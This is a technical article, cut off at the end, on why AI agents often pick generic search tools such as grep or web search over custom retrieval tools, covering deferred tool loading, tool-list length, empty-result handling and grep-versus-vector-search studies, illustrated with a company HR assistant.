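An agent may choose a familiar search tool because the harness recommends it. OpenAI advises developers to base their prompts on its Codex starter prompt, which tells the model to prefer `rg` (ripgrep) when searching for text or files and lists it among the default tools. A developer who adds `semantic_search` but leaves these lines in place is still telling the model to prefer `rg`. The trace alone would not show whether the model was following the prompt or a trained habit.

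A vague description, such as "Searches HR policies.", can have the same effect. The custom tool may also be less visible to the agent. In *The Install and Hope Problem with MCP Tools*, Shimo describes a semantic search tool called `mgrep` that Claude Code never used in over two weeks, despite instructions such as "MANDATORY: NEVER use built-in Grep". Shimo blames deferred loading, since the agent had to look up `mgrep` before it could call it, while the built-in Grep was ready at once. That may be right, but a trained preference for Grep would produce the same result, and one developer's log isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct. Another of Shimo's MCP tools had recorded 48 uses, so having to load a tool may not be enough to prevent its use.

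Generic tools also handle more requests. An agent can use grep on any text file and web search on almost any public subject, so their high share of calls may just reflect what the work requires. *SelfSearch* (2026) shows how much this can matter by tracking which newly introduced tools self-improving coding agents went on to use. The main GPT agent used a new text-search tool on 7.8% of tasks, but a new tool for replacing exact text on 76.6%. A similar DeepSeek agent used a new text-search tool on 21.6% of tasks. The text-search figures exclude grep commands, so the agents may have done many of their searches in the shell.

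A general reluctance to use new tools can't explain the difference between 7.8% and 76.6%. One likely reason is that grep already did the new search tool's job, while replacing text safely through the shell is awkward. Training could also have contributed, because coding harnesses often include a tool for replacing text.

*ToolSmith* (2026) found something similar with search agents that work with images. The system generates new tools, such as one that combines a reverse-image search with a database lookup in a single call. Agents made 27% of their calls to these tools on the kinds of task the tools were generated from, and 15% on other tasks. Agents evidently adopt new tools that save them steps, but in some failures the agent trusted a generated tool's wrong output over a correct result from an older tool.

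Finally, an agent can pick up a habit after training, from its own history. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) changed tools without notice and compared agents that had used the old version with agents new to the task. The experienced agents copied their earlier calls, even when the tool definition showed the change, and failed on most tasks, while the new agents mostly succeeded. Announcing the update barely helped. If the company assistant's memory file records earlier web searches about leave, the assistant might keep searching the web after the developer adds `policy_search`.

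### What would happen if the names were swapped

A developer can separate some of these explanations by swapping two tools' names. Suppose a coding agent has a tool named `grep` that runs an ordinary text search and one named `semantic_search` that queries an index, and the agent uses `grep` for 80% of its searches. The developer swaps only the names, leaving each tool's description, parameters and code unchanged, so the tool that queries the index is now called `grep`.

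| Cause of the preference | Where most calls go after the swap | A further check |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the name | The index, now named `grep` | The preference remains in a new session with no mention of `grep` in the instructions |
| Harness text that recommends `grep` | The index, now named `grep` | Deleting the text removes the preference |
| Earlier calls in the agent's history | The index, now named `grep` | The preference disappears in a new session |
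| A vague description of the index | The text search | A better description attracts more calls |
| Delayed visibility of the index | The text search | Loading both definitions at the start evens out the calls |
| A text search that handles more requests | The text search | The index gets more calls on questions that only it can answer |

The results may not fit the table neatly. Agents also learn a tool's arguments and outputs in training, so the agent might call the index because of its new name and then stop using it when the results look unfamiliar. If the agent sends the index search patterns such as `def .*leave`, the name has probably triggered a learned way of using grep. A name that contradicts the tool's description can also confuse a model, so the developer should include a third version with neutral names, such as `tool_a` and `tool_b`.

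No published experiment seems to have made this swap between a familiar search tool and a custom one. Studies of less familiar tools suggest that the name alone often has little effect. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), only 6 of 29 estimates showed a clear effect of the tool's name. When the tools for one task differed only in name, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen picked the first one on the list in 79% to 96% of trials. A developer who runs the swap test should also rotate the order of the tools, because a preference for the first position could look like a preference for a name.

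Wu and colleagues shuffled readable names across functions in their steering experiments. In five of seven models, the steered call used the name printed in the tool list, even where a reader would have expected a different name for that function. These models could apparently get each function's name from the prompt. By contrast, Lee and colleagues got better results from small models by giving tools the names the models tended to generate.

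Neither experiment used a name like `grep`, which coding models have probably written many thousands of times in training, so the name's effect could be much stronger. The company assistant's developer can run the test on web search too, but the built-in tool's name is fixed, so they would have to connect a web search service as a custom tool and then swap its name with that of `policy_search`.

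## How long tool lists and deferred loading hide a custom tool

The company assistant has had only two tools so far. Suppose the company also connects it to Slack, a calendar, a ticket system and several other services through MCP. `policy_search` is now one of 200 tools, and the harness may leave its definition out of the prompt.

### What a long list costs

Tool definitions take up room in the prompt. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of an agent whose 58 tools, from five services, take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. GitHub's 35 tools take about 26,000 tokens, Slack's 11 take 21,000, and the other 12 take 8,000. At PayPal, the full set of definitions took up 140,200 tokens, or 70% of a 200,000-token context window, according to *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026).

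A long list also makes it easier to pick the wrong tool. Anthropic reports that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong parameters, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that models confused Spotify's search with YouTube Music's. In *HumanMCP* (2026), three small models chose the right tool about 10 percentage points less often when given 100 tools than when given 10. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy, for example, fell from 98.4% to 88.2%.

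The assistant's 200 tools might include searches for Slack messages, shared files and support tickets, any of which could mention parental leave. If `policy_search` is near the end of the list, the preference for early positions described above also makes the assistant less likely to choose it.

### Deferred loading step by step

Anthropic's *Tool search tool* describes how deferred loading works for Claude:

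1. The developer sends all 200 definitions and marks most of them `defer_loading: true`.
2. The prompt includes a lookup tool and the definitions of any unmarked tools. Some harnesses add a short listing of the rest.
3. When the model needs another tool, it sends the lookup tool a query. Depending on the version, this is a text pattern or a phrase in ordinary language.
4. Anthropic's server compares the query with each tool's name and description and with the names and descriptions of its parameters. For ordinary language it uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. It returns up to five tools by default.
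5. The server adds the full definitions of those tools to the conversation.
6. The model chooses one and calls it.

Deferred loading usually cuts the tokens used by tool definitions by over 85%, but each lookup requires an extra exchange with the model. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* reports a similar reduction, from 40% of the context budget to under 5%.

The listing in step 2 determines whether the model's context shows that there is anything to look up. Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP* explains that Claude Code loads the names of all tools, along with any instructions from the MCP servers. Anthropic's plain API adds no listing, so nothing in the context shows that `policy_search` exists unless the system prompt mentions it or a lookup happens to find it.

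*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 coding agents, found that Codex defers MCP tools by default and searches for them with BM25. Hermes defers them only when MCP and plugin definitions would fill more than 10% of the context window.

### Built-in search skips the lookup

According to GitHub, the Copilot CLI loads every tool when there are fewer than about 30. Above that number, it still loads its built-in tools, including `grep`, `glob` and `bash`, but defers MCP tools until the agent looks them up. The Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, also loads core tools such as Bash at the start and by default defers MCP tools, including those the developer writes.

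When a custom code search tool such as `semantic_search` is deferred, a coding agent has to look it up before calling it, whereas it can run `grep` in one step. The agent also has to decide to do the lookup before it has read the definition that would show a better tool exists. Its choice at that point is between `grep` and a lookup that may find nothing.

The disadvantage mostly disappears after the first successful lookup, because the tool's definition stays in the conversation. In the Agent SDK, however, the agent loses the definition when the harness condenses the messages containing that lookup, so an agent could use the custom search for an hour and then go back to grep.

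No published experiment seems to have run the same agent on the same questions with a custom search tool deferred and then loaded, so we don't know how often deferral makes an agent bypass the tool. Users' reports are hard to interpret. In *MCP Tools are hard to find for the agent in workspaces* (2026), a user of the code editor Cursor wrote that after Cursor introduced deferred loading, its agent still found MCP tools eventually, but no longer on the first try. Someone on the forum pointed out that the agent was looking in the workspace's folder although the user had set up the tools globally, and suspected a bug in the lookup.

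### A failed lookup for `policy_search`

Suppose the developer defers `policy_search` with its original, short definition and leaves `web_search` loaded. An employee then asks about parental leave.

The model may search the web immediately, since it has a tool that seems good enough. If it does look for other tools, it might send the pattern `parental|leave`, which matches any tool whose definition contains either word. The definition of `policy_search` contains neither. It has only the tool's name, the description "Searches HR policies.", the parameter name `query` and the parameter description "What to look for". The lookup instead returns the Slack server's `slack_leave_channel`, because its name contains "leave".

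The model now has a tool for leaving a chat channel, but nothing in its context indicates that a policy collection exists. It searches the web and reports 70 days. If no tool had matched, the API would have returned an empty list without an error, so a developer who checks only for errors would miss the problem.

*SING* (2026), a study of tool discovery, distinguishes lookups with a poorly formed query from those in which a reasonable query misses the tool. The two problems need different fixes. The pattern `parental|leave` was reasonable, so the developer should fix the tool's definition. If the model had searched for "employment law", the better fix would be to explain in the system prompt what the company's tools cover.

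The longer definition proposed earlier would have matched because it mentions "parental and sick leave". A search for the exact phrase "parental leave" would also have found it, because the sample query in the parameter's description contains that phrase. Examples seemed to do little for agents that could already see the tool, but they can help an agent find a deferred one.

### How often lookups find the right tool

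In Anthropic's internal tests on MCP tasks with large tool libraries, accuracy rose with tool search from 49% to 74% for Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tools or tasks. The newer model gained less because it was already much more accurate with the full tool list, so current models may gain even less.

Tests by two other companies have been less favorable, though both have an interest in Anthropic's feature doing badly. Arcade, which sells software for running agent tools, loaded 4,027 tools and tried 25 simple requests, such as sending an email. Searching by text pattern turned up the right tool for 14 requests, and searching with BM25 did so for 16. One miss returned `Youtube_SearchForVideos` where the test expected `Youtube_SearchVideos`, so the true rate may be somewhat higher. Stacklok reports that Anthropic's lookup found the right tool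 48% of the time and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it 34% of the time, compared with 98% and 94% for Stacklok's own product.

Microsoft's *Tool search* is more informative because it reports weak results for Microsoft's own product. On a benchmark with over 44,000 tools, the top ten results contained only 40% to 46% of the right tools. Many descriptions used technical terms instead of the words people use in requests. Microsoft then added people's usual wording to the search index, which raised the agents' accuracy by about 55% and brought it within about 4% of their accuracy with the full tool list. If these are relative changes, accuracy before the fix was only about 62% of the full-list level. So deferred loading can make an agent considerably worse when the tool descriptions are poor.

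Daniel Vaughan's *GPT-5.4 Computer Use and Tool Search in Codex CLI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tool search cut token use by 47% with no loss of accuracy on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers.

Some of the variation probably comes from how many lookups the agent makes. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), agents could search a registry of 511 tools repeatedly while they worked. The search only matched keywords, but the three strongest models found 87% to 88% of the tools they needed and called 81% to 83%.

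He and colleagues tested the effect of repeated lookups on tasks that needed at least three tools. A search of the whole catalogue found 84% to 88% of the right tools when requests spelled out what was needed, but 46% to 48% when requests only implied it. On the indirect requests, Claude 4 called exactly the right set of tools 3% of the time if the harness searched once at the start, and 47% if it searched again before every step. The parental-leave question needs only one tool, so the agent is less likely to fail with a single lookup. Still, the developer could tell the agent to try a second lookup with different words before it searches the web.

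Even a better model can't choose a tool that the search didn't return. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) trained a small model to pick the necessary tools from 22 to 30 search results. With a catalogue of 42 tools, the model selected every necessary tool on all 79 test tasks. This fell to 65% of tasks with 200 tools and 44% with 2,000. In every failure, the search had left out at least one necessary tool.

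### Where agents fail in a large catalogue

In *Hell or High Water* (2025), Wang, Hager and colleagues examined why agents fail when they have to find tools among thousands. They turned database queries into 4,450 functions and gave agents 830 questions. Each question had at least two separate solutions, one using a single function and another combining several. Agents could search for functions and then read their documentation. Names such as `function_987` gave no hint of what a function did.

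The researchers also disabled the first useful function that the agent tried. They told the agent that the function was unavailable and that it should try a different one. The five models answered 42% to 71% of the questions correctly when the function worked, and 23% to 41% when it was disabled. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but their accuracy also fell.

This is how the failures broke down when the agents faced the obstacle:

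| What went wrong | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Range across five models |
|---|---|---|
| The right function never appeared in the search results | 57% | 53–66% |
| It appeared, but the agent never used it | 26% | 12–26% |
| The agent used only part of a chain of functions, or the wrong order | 12% | 7–14% |
| The agent tried the right function but gave up on it | 6% | 6–14% |

(The Gemini column adds up to 101% because of rounding in the published figures.)

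More than half of the failures therefore happened before the agent could choose correctly. The researchers suggest that badly written queries were part of the cause.

Another test removed the search tool and put between 3 and 81 functions directly in Gemini's prompt. The smallest list contained only the functions needed for the question.

| Functions in the prompt | Questions failed | Never used the right function | Tried it but gave up |
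|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 211 | 69 (33%) | 108 (51%) |
| 9 | 332 | 152 (46%) | 101 (30%) |
| 27 | 451 | 247 (55%) | 128 (28%) |
| 81 | 510 | 280 (55%) | 151 (30%) |

(The remaining failures involved chains of functions. The counts in the last two columns follow from the published percentages.)

The number of times Gemini overlooked a function in its prompt quadrupled as the list grew from 3 functions to 81, with most of the increase occurring by 27. Gemini failed 489 questions when it had to search all 4,450 functions, and about as many when 81 functions were in its prompt. A tool can therefore be about as easy to miss in a long visible list as when the model has to search for it.

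All five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are far behind the best models of late 2026, so current agents should fail less often. The test was also unusually hard because an agent that had already found one solution had to find another, and the tools had names like `function_987`, which are much harder to recognize than a name like `policy_search`.

When the researchers left only functions that couldn't answer the question, Llama 3.3 gave up fairly readily, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying.

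### How many candidates to show

A lookup that returns more tools is more likely to include the right one, but so is a random selection. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, used a score that corrects for this. If $P_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the shortlist contains the right tool and $P_{\text{rand}}$ is how often a random shortlist of the same length would, the score in bits is

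$$\text{BoR} = \log_2\left(\frac{P_{\text{obs}}}{P_{\text{rand}}}\right)$$

BoR stands for "bits over random", and each bit means that the lookup does twice as well as chance. With $N$ tools, one of them right, a random shortlist of $K$ tools contains it with probability $K/N$. Suppose the assistant has 50 tools and its shortlist includes `policy_search` 80% of the time:

| Tools shown | Right tool included | Included by chance | Score |
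|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 10% | 3 bits |
| 20 | 80% | 40% | 1 bit |
| 40 | 80% | 80% | 0 bits |

With 40 tools shown, the lookup does no better than drawing names from a hat.

A list of all 50 tools would also score zero, because it is certain to include the right one. The zero means that the harness selected nothing, but the model might still choose perfectly. *The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the score, links the zero for Anthropic's 58-tool example to the wrong choices that Anthropic reports. The score can't establish that link, because it doesn't measure how the model chooses from the list.

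The later study did measure that. The researchers pooled 370 functions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and ranked them with BM25 for each of 120 requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to choose exactly one tool from a shortlist. Some shortlists had a fixed length. For others, a small program trained to earn a high score went down the ranking and decided after each tool whether to stop.

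| Shortlist | Contained the right tool | Claude chose it when present | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tool | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 5 tools | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |
| Variable, 2.2 tools on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |

Claude chose more accurately from shorter lists, but the fixed list of five gave the best overall result because it contained the right tool more often. The trade-off was sharpest for the 23 requests where BM25 had ranked the right tool second to fifth. With the fixed list, Claude picked the right tool for 61% of these requests. The variable-length list included the right tool for only 62% of them. Claude picked it 77% of the time when it was included, so it was right on about 48% of these requests overall.

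Short lists may also improve Claude's choices less than it appears. The two percentages of correct choices cover different requests, and the variable lists may have missed the harder ones. The pool contained near-duplicates such as `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`, so some of the "wrong" choices might have worked.

The quality of the ranking mattered more than the length of the list. On another benchmark, with 100 candidate tools, BM25 put the right tool first for 33% of requests, and a method that compares meanings did for 60%. The program showed 81 tools on average with BM25 and about 2 with the other method. BM25 did badly because requests and tool definitions often shared no words, as with a question about "time dilation" and a tool named `reflect_notes`.

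Anthropic's default of five candidates therefore seems reasonable when descriptions are good. For the company assistant, leaving out the right tool is probably worse than adding a few extra ones, because an agent that doesn't find `policy_search` can search the web instead. In this experiment, Claude had to pick something from the list.

### Keeping the custom tool in view

The most direct remedy is to exempt `policy_search` from deferral.

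| Where the agent runs | How to keep the tool loaded |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's or OpenAI's API | Don't set `defer_loading: true` for it |
| Claude Code | Set `alwaysLoad` to `true` for its MCP server |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Set `deferTools` to `"never"` for its MCP server |
| Microsoft Foundry | Set `pin` to `True` for the tool |

Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most frequently used tools loaded. But frequency is a poor guide for a tool the agent has been bypassing, because bypassing it keeps its usage low. Microsoft's product can automatically pin tools based on how often they are used, which could leave `policy_search` hidden indefinitely. The developer should pin it by hand if the agent gives wrong answers without it.

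In Claude Code, `alwaysLoad` applies to every tool on a server, so `policy_search` is best placed on a server with few tools. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a tool that its author has marked for deferral can stay deferred in some configurations even if the developer sets `alwaysLoad` for the server, so the developer should check that the tool's definition reaches the prompt.

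If the tool has to stay deferred, the MCP server's instructions can tell the model when to look for it. Claude Code loads these at the start of a session and cuts them off at 2 KB, so the important part should come first:

```text
This server searches our company's HR policies. Look up its tools whenever an
employee asks what they are entitled to or must do at work, even if the
question does not mention the company.
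```

An agent on the plain API needs the same text in its system prompt.

Names and descriptions now also have to work as search terms. In Anthropic's example, `search_slack_messages` turns up for a wider range of requests than `query_slack`. If a harness lists only names, the model may have no other information about a tool before a lookup, so `hr_policy_search` would be clearer than `policy_search`. Microsoft's product also has a field for words used only by the search index. A developer could add terms such as "maternity", "paternity" and "time off" there without making the definition longer.

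The last option is to shorten the list. Anthropic advises loading everything when there are fewer than about ten tools, so the original two-tool assistant needs no deferral. Claude Code can also defer definitions only when they exceed 10% of the context window. The company could disconnect services that the assistant rarely needs, or run a separate HR assistant with only a few tools. Removing `web_search` would also shorten the list, but it would limit what the assistant can answer.

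## When agents fall back to generic search, and when they are right to

An agent can call the right tool first and still fall back to web search. Suppose an employee asks, "How much paternity leave do I get?", and the assistant calls `policy_search` with the query `paternity`. The company gives every new parent 120 days, but its policy says "parental leave" throughout. If the tool matches only exact words, it finds nothing, and the model then decides what to do next with a failed policy search in its context.

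### What an empty result leaves open

The shortest reply the tool could send is this:

```json
{ "results": [] }
```

A search of company documents for "paternity leave" may return nothing because the company has no such policy or because the policy uses a different word. The index may also be broken, or the employee's account may not have permission to read the document. The model can't tell these cases apart, and another query would help only if the wording was the problem. A web search will probably return something in every case, so the model has some reason to try it next.

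A longer reply removes most of the doubt:

```json
{
  "results": [],
  "message": "No policy contains the word 'paternity'. This search matches exact words only. Policies on related subjects: 'Parental leave', 'Adoption leave'. Search for one of these before using another source."
}
```

The result now shows that the search ran normally, why it found nothing and what to try next. It also puts the words "Parental leave" in the context just before the next call, which should make a second call to `policy_search` more likely. The developer needs a source for the suggestions, such as a short list of synonyms. GitHub put similar recovery advice in its review agent's prompt, but a message in the result appears only when the agent needs it.

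An error message should likewise make clear whether a retry could help. "Temporarily unavailable, retry once" gives the agent a reason to repeat the call. If the message is "this account cannot read the leave policy", neither a retry nor a web search will find the right answer, so the agent should refer the employee to HR.

A slow reply affects the agent's next choice of tool only if the harness adds a timeout error or the duration of each call to the context, because the model can't otherwise detect the delay.

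Returning too much text can hurt an agent's performance as much as returning too little. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Tongyi DeepResearch, the agent that neglected its new image tools in the experiment described earlier, on 830 difficult questions with a collection of 100,195 web pages. When each search returned short snippets and the agent chose which pages to open, it answered 34.7% of the questions correctly and took in about 68,000 tokens per question. When each search returned the full text of every result, it answered 13.6% correctly and took in 142,000 tokens.

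### Recovering after zero hits

The same study tested a search tool with built-in recovery. The agent writes Boolean queries, which combine exact conditions with AND, OR and NOT. For example, to find government heatwave plans that recommend closing schools, it can require "heatwave plan" in a page's title, "school closure" in a section and a date after 2020, and exclude pages whose titles mention workplace safety.

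Such precise queries often match nothing. When that happens, the tool looks for pages that meet some of the conditions and sorts them by how many they meet. If no page meets any, it ranks the whole collection with BM25, using the words the agent was searching for. It never loosens a query that has already matched something.

This recovery step handled 36.8% to 53.7% of search calls, depending on the question set. On the 830 difficult questions, the complete system scored 37.2%, and removing the recovery step lowered that by 6.4 points. The agent had no other search tool, so it gave more wrong answers without the step. An assistant that also had web search would probably have switched to it after some of those empty lists.

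Recovery of this kind would help with the query `paternity leave`, because the word "leave" matches the right policy, but not with `paternity` alone, since BM25 also needs a shared word. For that query, the tool needs a synonym list or a search that compares meanings. The tool should also label approximate matches as approximate, because the assistant might otherwise mistake the sick-leave policy for the answer.

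### Relying on a bad result

Sticking with a tool is a mistake if its results are wrong. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents pass on false results. For web search, they gave 14 models 418 factual questions and rewrote the search results to contain a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one.

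The models repeated the planted answer 68.0% of the time when it appeared in their results. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they repeated it 56.4% of the time. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they answered without searching, but several changed their answer to Albert II when given the altered results. The models repeated absurd replacements, such as "11" as the name of the chancellor, 12.6% of the time. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 repeated the plausible wrong answers about half the time.

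Agents often made more tool calls when the results were false, and in their reasoning they sometimes questioned a result or even included the right answer. They still gave the user the false answer, rarely with a warning. The test was harsh because each question had one fixed wrong answer, which further searches appeared to confirm. Ordinary web results are usually less consistent. An index of company policies is closer to the test, because an outdated leave policy would turn up in every search about leave.

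The company assistant, though, is right to replace the 70 days it remembers with the policy's 120. Yang and colleagues found that instructions to verify results reduced the use of false results across all three kinds of tool they tested, with little loss of accuracy when the results were correct. But a general instruction to check every answer against a second source could send the assistant to the web, where it would find 70 days and might wrongly change its answer. An instruction to check the date the policy took effect would be better.

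### Grep against vector search

An agent's answers may not get worse if it abandons an indexed search for grep. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with vector search on 116 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about long chat histories. Vector search turns texts and queries into lists of numbers called embeddings and returns the texts whose embeddings are closest to the query's. One LongMemEval question asks how many weeks ago the user met an aunt and received a crystal chandelier (reproduced in *LMEB*, 2026).

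The researchers ran five models in four harnesses: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Chronos, which they built. They enabled only one search method in each run, so the study compares the methods, not how agents choose between them. The search results either appeared inline, directly in the context, or went to a file that the agent had to open or search. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

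| Harness | Model | grep, inline | Vector, inline | grep, file | Vector, file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 83.6 | 80.2 | 81.9 |
| Chronos | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.4 | 82.8 | 79.3 | 76.7 |
| Chronos | GPT-5.4 | 89.7 | 81.9 | 87.1 | 75.0 |
| Chronos | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.2 | 62.9 | 85.3 | 72.4 |
| Chronos | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.6 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 81.9 |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.4 | 93.1 | 75.9 | 55.2 | 67.2 |
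| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.1 | 67.2 | 68.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 68.1 | 79.3 |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.2 | 44.0 | 37.1 | 32.8 |

When results were returned inline, grep beat vector search in all ten rows, by 2 to 23 points. When results were written to files, vector search won in five of the ten. The largest drop was for grep in Codex, from 108 correct answers to 64. The search was the same, but the agent needed an extra step to read the results.

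Grep's wins in every inline comparison are weaker evidence than they look. Chronos begins every run by giving the model 15 vector search results, so its grep scores include some help from vector search. When a second experiment repeated the inline comparison on the full chat histories, vector search won in five of nine rows. Haiku in Claude Code scored 81.9% with grep, up from 55.2% in the first experiment, and Opus scored 94.0%, up from 76.7%. The settings were nominally the same, so something other than the search method moved scores by as much as 27 points.

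The second experiment also varied how much irrelevant conversation surrounded the answer, from 5 chat sessions in total to the full set of 39 to 66. Which method won depended more on the model and harness than on the amount of text. Vector search was often ahead with few sessions, contrary to the common rule of thumb that grep is good enough for small collections and breaks down on large ones.

Sen and colleagues don't claim that grep is better in general. Their questions often ask for an exact date, number or preference that appears word for word in the chat, and grep suits such questions because it matches text. An agent that uses grep for them may be choosing well.

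### When the agent can't guess the words

Grep did far worse when the question and the answer used different words. In *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 184 researchers to look back at 207 of their own computer science projects. The researchers described what they had wanted to know at the start and judged which earlier papers had helped or could have helped. An agent was given one of 894 of these research questions and had to search 191,000 papers for the ones the researchers had identified.

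While searching, GPT-4.1 came across 8% of the relevant papers when it used grep over titles and abstracts, and 46% when it used vector search. With grep, its final top 20 contained 6% of the relevant papers for broad questions and 9% for narrower ones, compared with 37% and 43% with vector search. Vector search without an agent did slightly better, at 38% and 46%.

Claude Fable 5.1 did about as well with grep as with vector search. Its top 20 contained 52% and 48% of the relevant papers with grep, and 51% and 49% with vector search. The finished projects may have been in Fable's training data, in which case it could search for titles or phrases it had already learned. It may also be better at generating search terms. Kim and colleagues therefore report its results only as a comparison.

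A model can't have memorized a company's private policies, so the company assistant would have only the second of these advantages. But a few hundred HR policies are much easier to search than 191,000 papers, and a model can read the full list of titles.

### The case for simple search

The best-known defense of simple search comes from Boris Cherny, the lead engineer of Claude Code. In the Latent Space podcast episode *Claude Code*, he said that very early versions indexed the codebase and used off-the-shelf vector search, which worked "pretty well". The team then tried several alternatives and settled on letting the model run glob and grep as many times as it needed. Cherny said this beat everything else "by a lot", though he based that judgment mostly on "vibes", along with some internal benchmarks.

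Cherny's two other reasons were that an index falls out of step with the code as people edit it and that storing it creates a security risk. Working without an index takes more time and more tokens. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026) repeats the point about outdated indexes with the example of a search that returns a function the team renamed two weeks earlier, with no sign that anything has changed. Cat Wu, Claude Code's product head, has reported no measurable gains from semantic code-navigation tools, according to NeuronFeed's *Augment Code challenges lean AI coding harness approach with semantic retrieval*.

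Simple tools also tend to fail in milder ways. *Why Coding Agents Still Use grep as Their Search Backbone* argues that grep's usual fault is returning irrelevant matches, which a model can filter out, while more complex code-navigation tools can crash or wrongly return nothing. But grep can also miss relevant text. A grep for `paternity` in the company's policy files would return nothing, just like the call to `policy_search`.

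Exact keyword search is also more predictable. It returns exactly the documents that contain the query's words, so the agent can work out from one poor result how to change the query. The agent learns much less from a search engine that adds synonyms and reorders results by past users' clicks without showing either step, because a sensible rewording might make the results worse for reasons that never appear in the context.

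This is a reason to use plain tools, but they don't have to be generic. `policy_search` can be a basic keyword search, as long as its description states that it matches only exact words, not synonyms.

### The case for a specialized index

Most arguments for grep depend on it being able to reach the right files. The company assistant's generic tool is web search, which can't reach the HR policies, so no amount of rewording will produce the right answer. Even for code, where grep can search everything, the supplier Augment Code argues that indexing is worthwhile in large private codebases because they weren't in the model's training data.

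An index that compares meanings also helps when people and documents use different words. Rogut (2026), in *Benchmarking semantic code retrieval on Claude Code*, added semantic search to Claude Code and ran 50 coding tasks for which human annotators had marked the files an agent should inspect. Semantic search did better when related code used different names in different places, while grep did better when an early search turned up a name the agent could follow from file to file.

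The share of opened files that were relevant rose from 65% to 87%, but part of the increase came from a new limit of 50 lines per read. Unmodified Claude Code still found the largest share of the relevant files, because it opened so many files. Rogut works for turbopuffer, which sells the search database used in the test.

The advantage can be much larger when a question requires counting or combining records. In *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, Goyal (2026) gave agents questions about GitHub issues and code changes. An agent that queried a database with SQL got every answer right, cost $0.51 and took 45 seconds. An agent with only shell commands got 52.7% right, cost $3.34 and took 401 seconds. A third agent had both and used grep to check the database's answers. It also got every answer right, but used about twice as many tokens as the SQL agent.

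Repeated searching uses a lot of tokens and time, even when it works. *LMEB* tested a grep agent on questions about past conversations. The agent beat the embedding models, though it ran on a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It used an average of 80,300 tokens on each simple question and 208,600 on each question that required several memories, which still cost less than one US cent per question at that model's price. Time can matter more than money, since grep reads the whole collection at every search. Cursor's developers saw single searches take over 15 seconds in very large codebases.

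An outdated index is a more serious problem when the collection changes often. Programmers may change code every few minutes, and an agent that searches for a line it has just written will keep repeating the search without success if the index doesn't contain that line yet. HR policies change a few times a year, so updating the index every night is enough. The web also has outdated pages, which the assistant's developer can't correct.

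A specialized index can also save the model from guessing which source applies. A web search might return an old copy of the company's handbook, a blog post about its benefits and a page on national law, while a specialized index can hold only the policies in force. CS145's *Case Study 1.3* reports a related result for questions about Anthropic's own business data. The model alone answered 21% correctly, which rose to 95% after the company added agreed definitions, directed the model to the relevant documents and checked its answers. The company made these changes together, so the share of the improvement due to better sources is unknown.

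Not every collection needs its own tool. Elastic's *The shell tool is not a silver bullet for context engineering* recommends starting with one general search tool, logging what the agent does, and building a specialized tool when the same kind of query keeps recurring or failing. Elastic sells search software, but this advice would lead many developers to build fewer search tools.

### What counts as a wrong choice

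An agent's use of generic search is a wrong choice if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The custom retrieval tool would have given a better answer.
2. It would have given an equally good answer at lower cost, counting tokens, money and waiting time.
3. A policy required the agent to use it, for example because the company has to be able to show which document an answer came from.

The first two conditions apply to a kind of question rather than a single answer. If the company happened to offer exactly the legal minimum, a web search would produce the right number of days, but it would still be the wrong way to answer questions about entitlements because it fails whenever the company's rules differ from the law.

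Each call in a trace should be judged separately. For the question about paternity leave, the agent was right to call `policy_search` but wrong to turn to the web after getting an empty list, because a search for "parental leave" would have found the policy. But if the tool returned the empty list and nothing else, the developer should fix the tool's reply before blaming the model. For the earlier question about jury service, which no company policy covers, the agent would have been right to search the web after one reworded attempt.

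The cost of building the index matters when the developer decides whether to build the tool, but not under the second condition, because the company has already paid it by the time the agent chooses. The size of the savings also matters. JetBrains measured savings of mostly a few percent from its search package, so an agent that uses grep there may be making a wrong choice that has little effect.

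The definition doesn't cover a custom tool that is slightly less accurate but uses far fewer tokens. The developer then has to decide whether the extra accuracy of generic search justifies the extra tokens. An extra 80,000 tokens might be reasonable for a question about someone's parental leave, but not for one about where to park.

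## Restricting the choice instead of persuading the model

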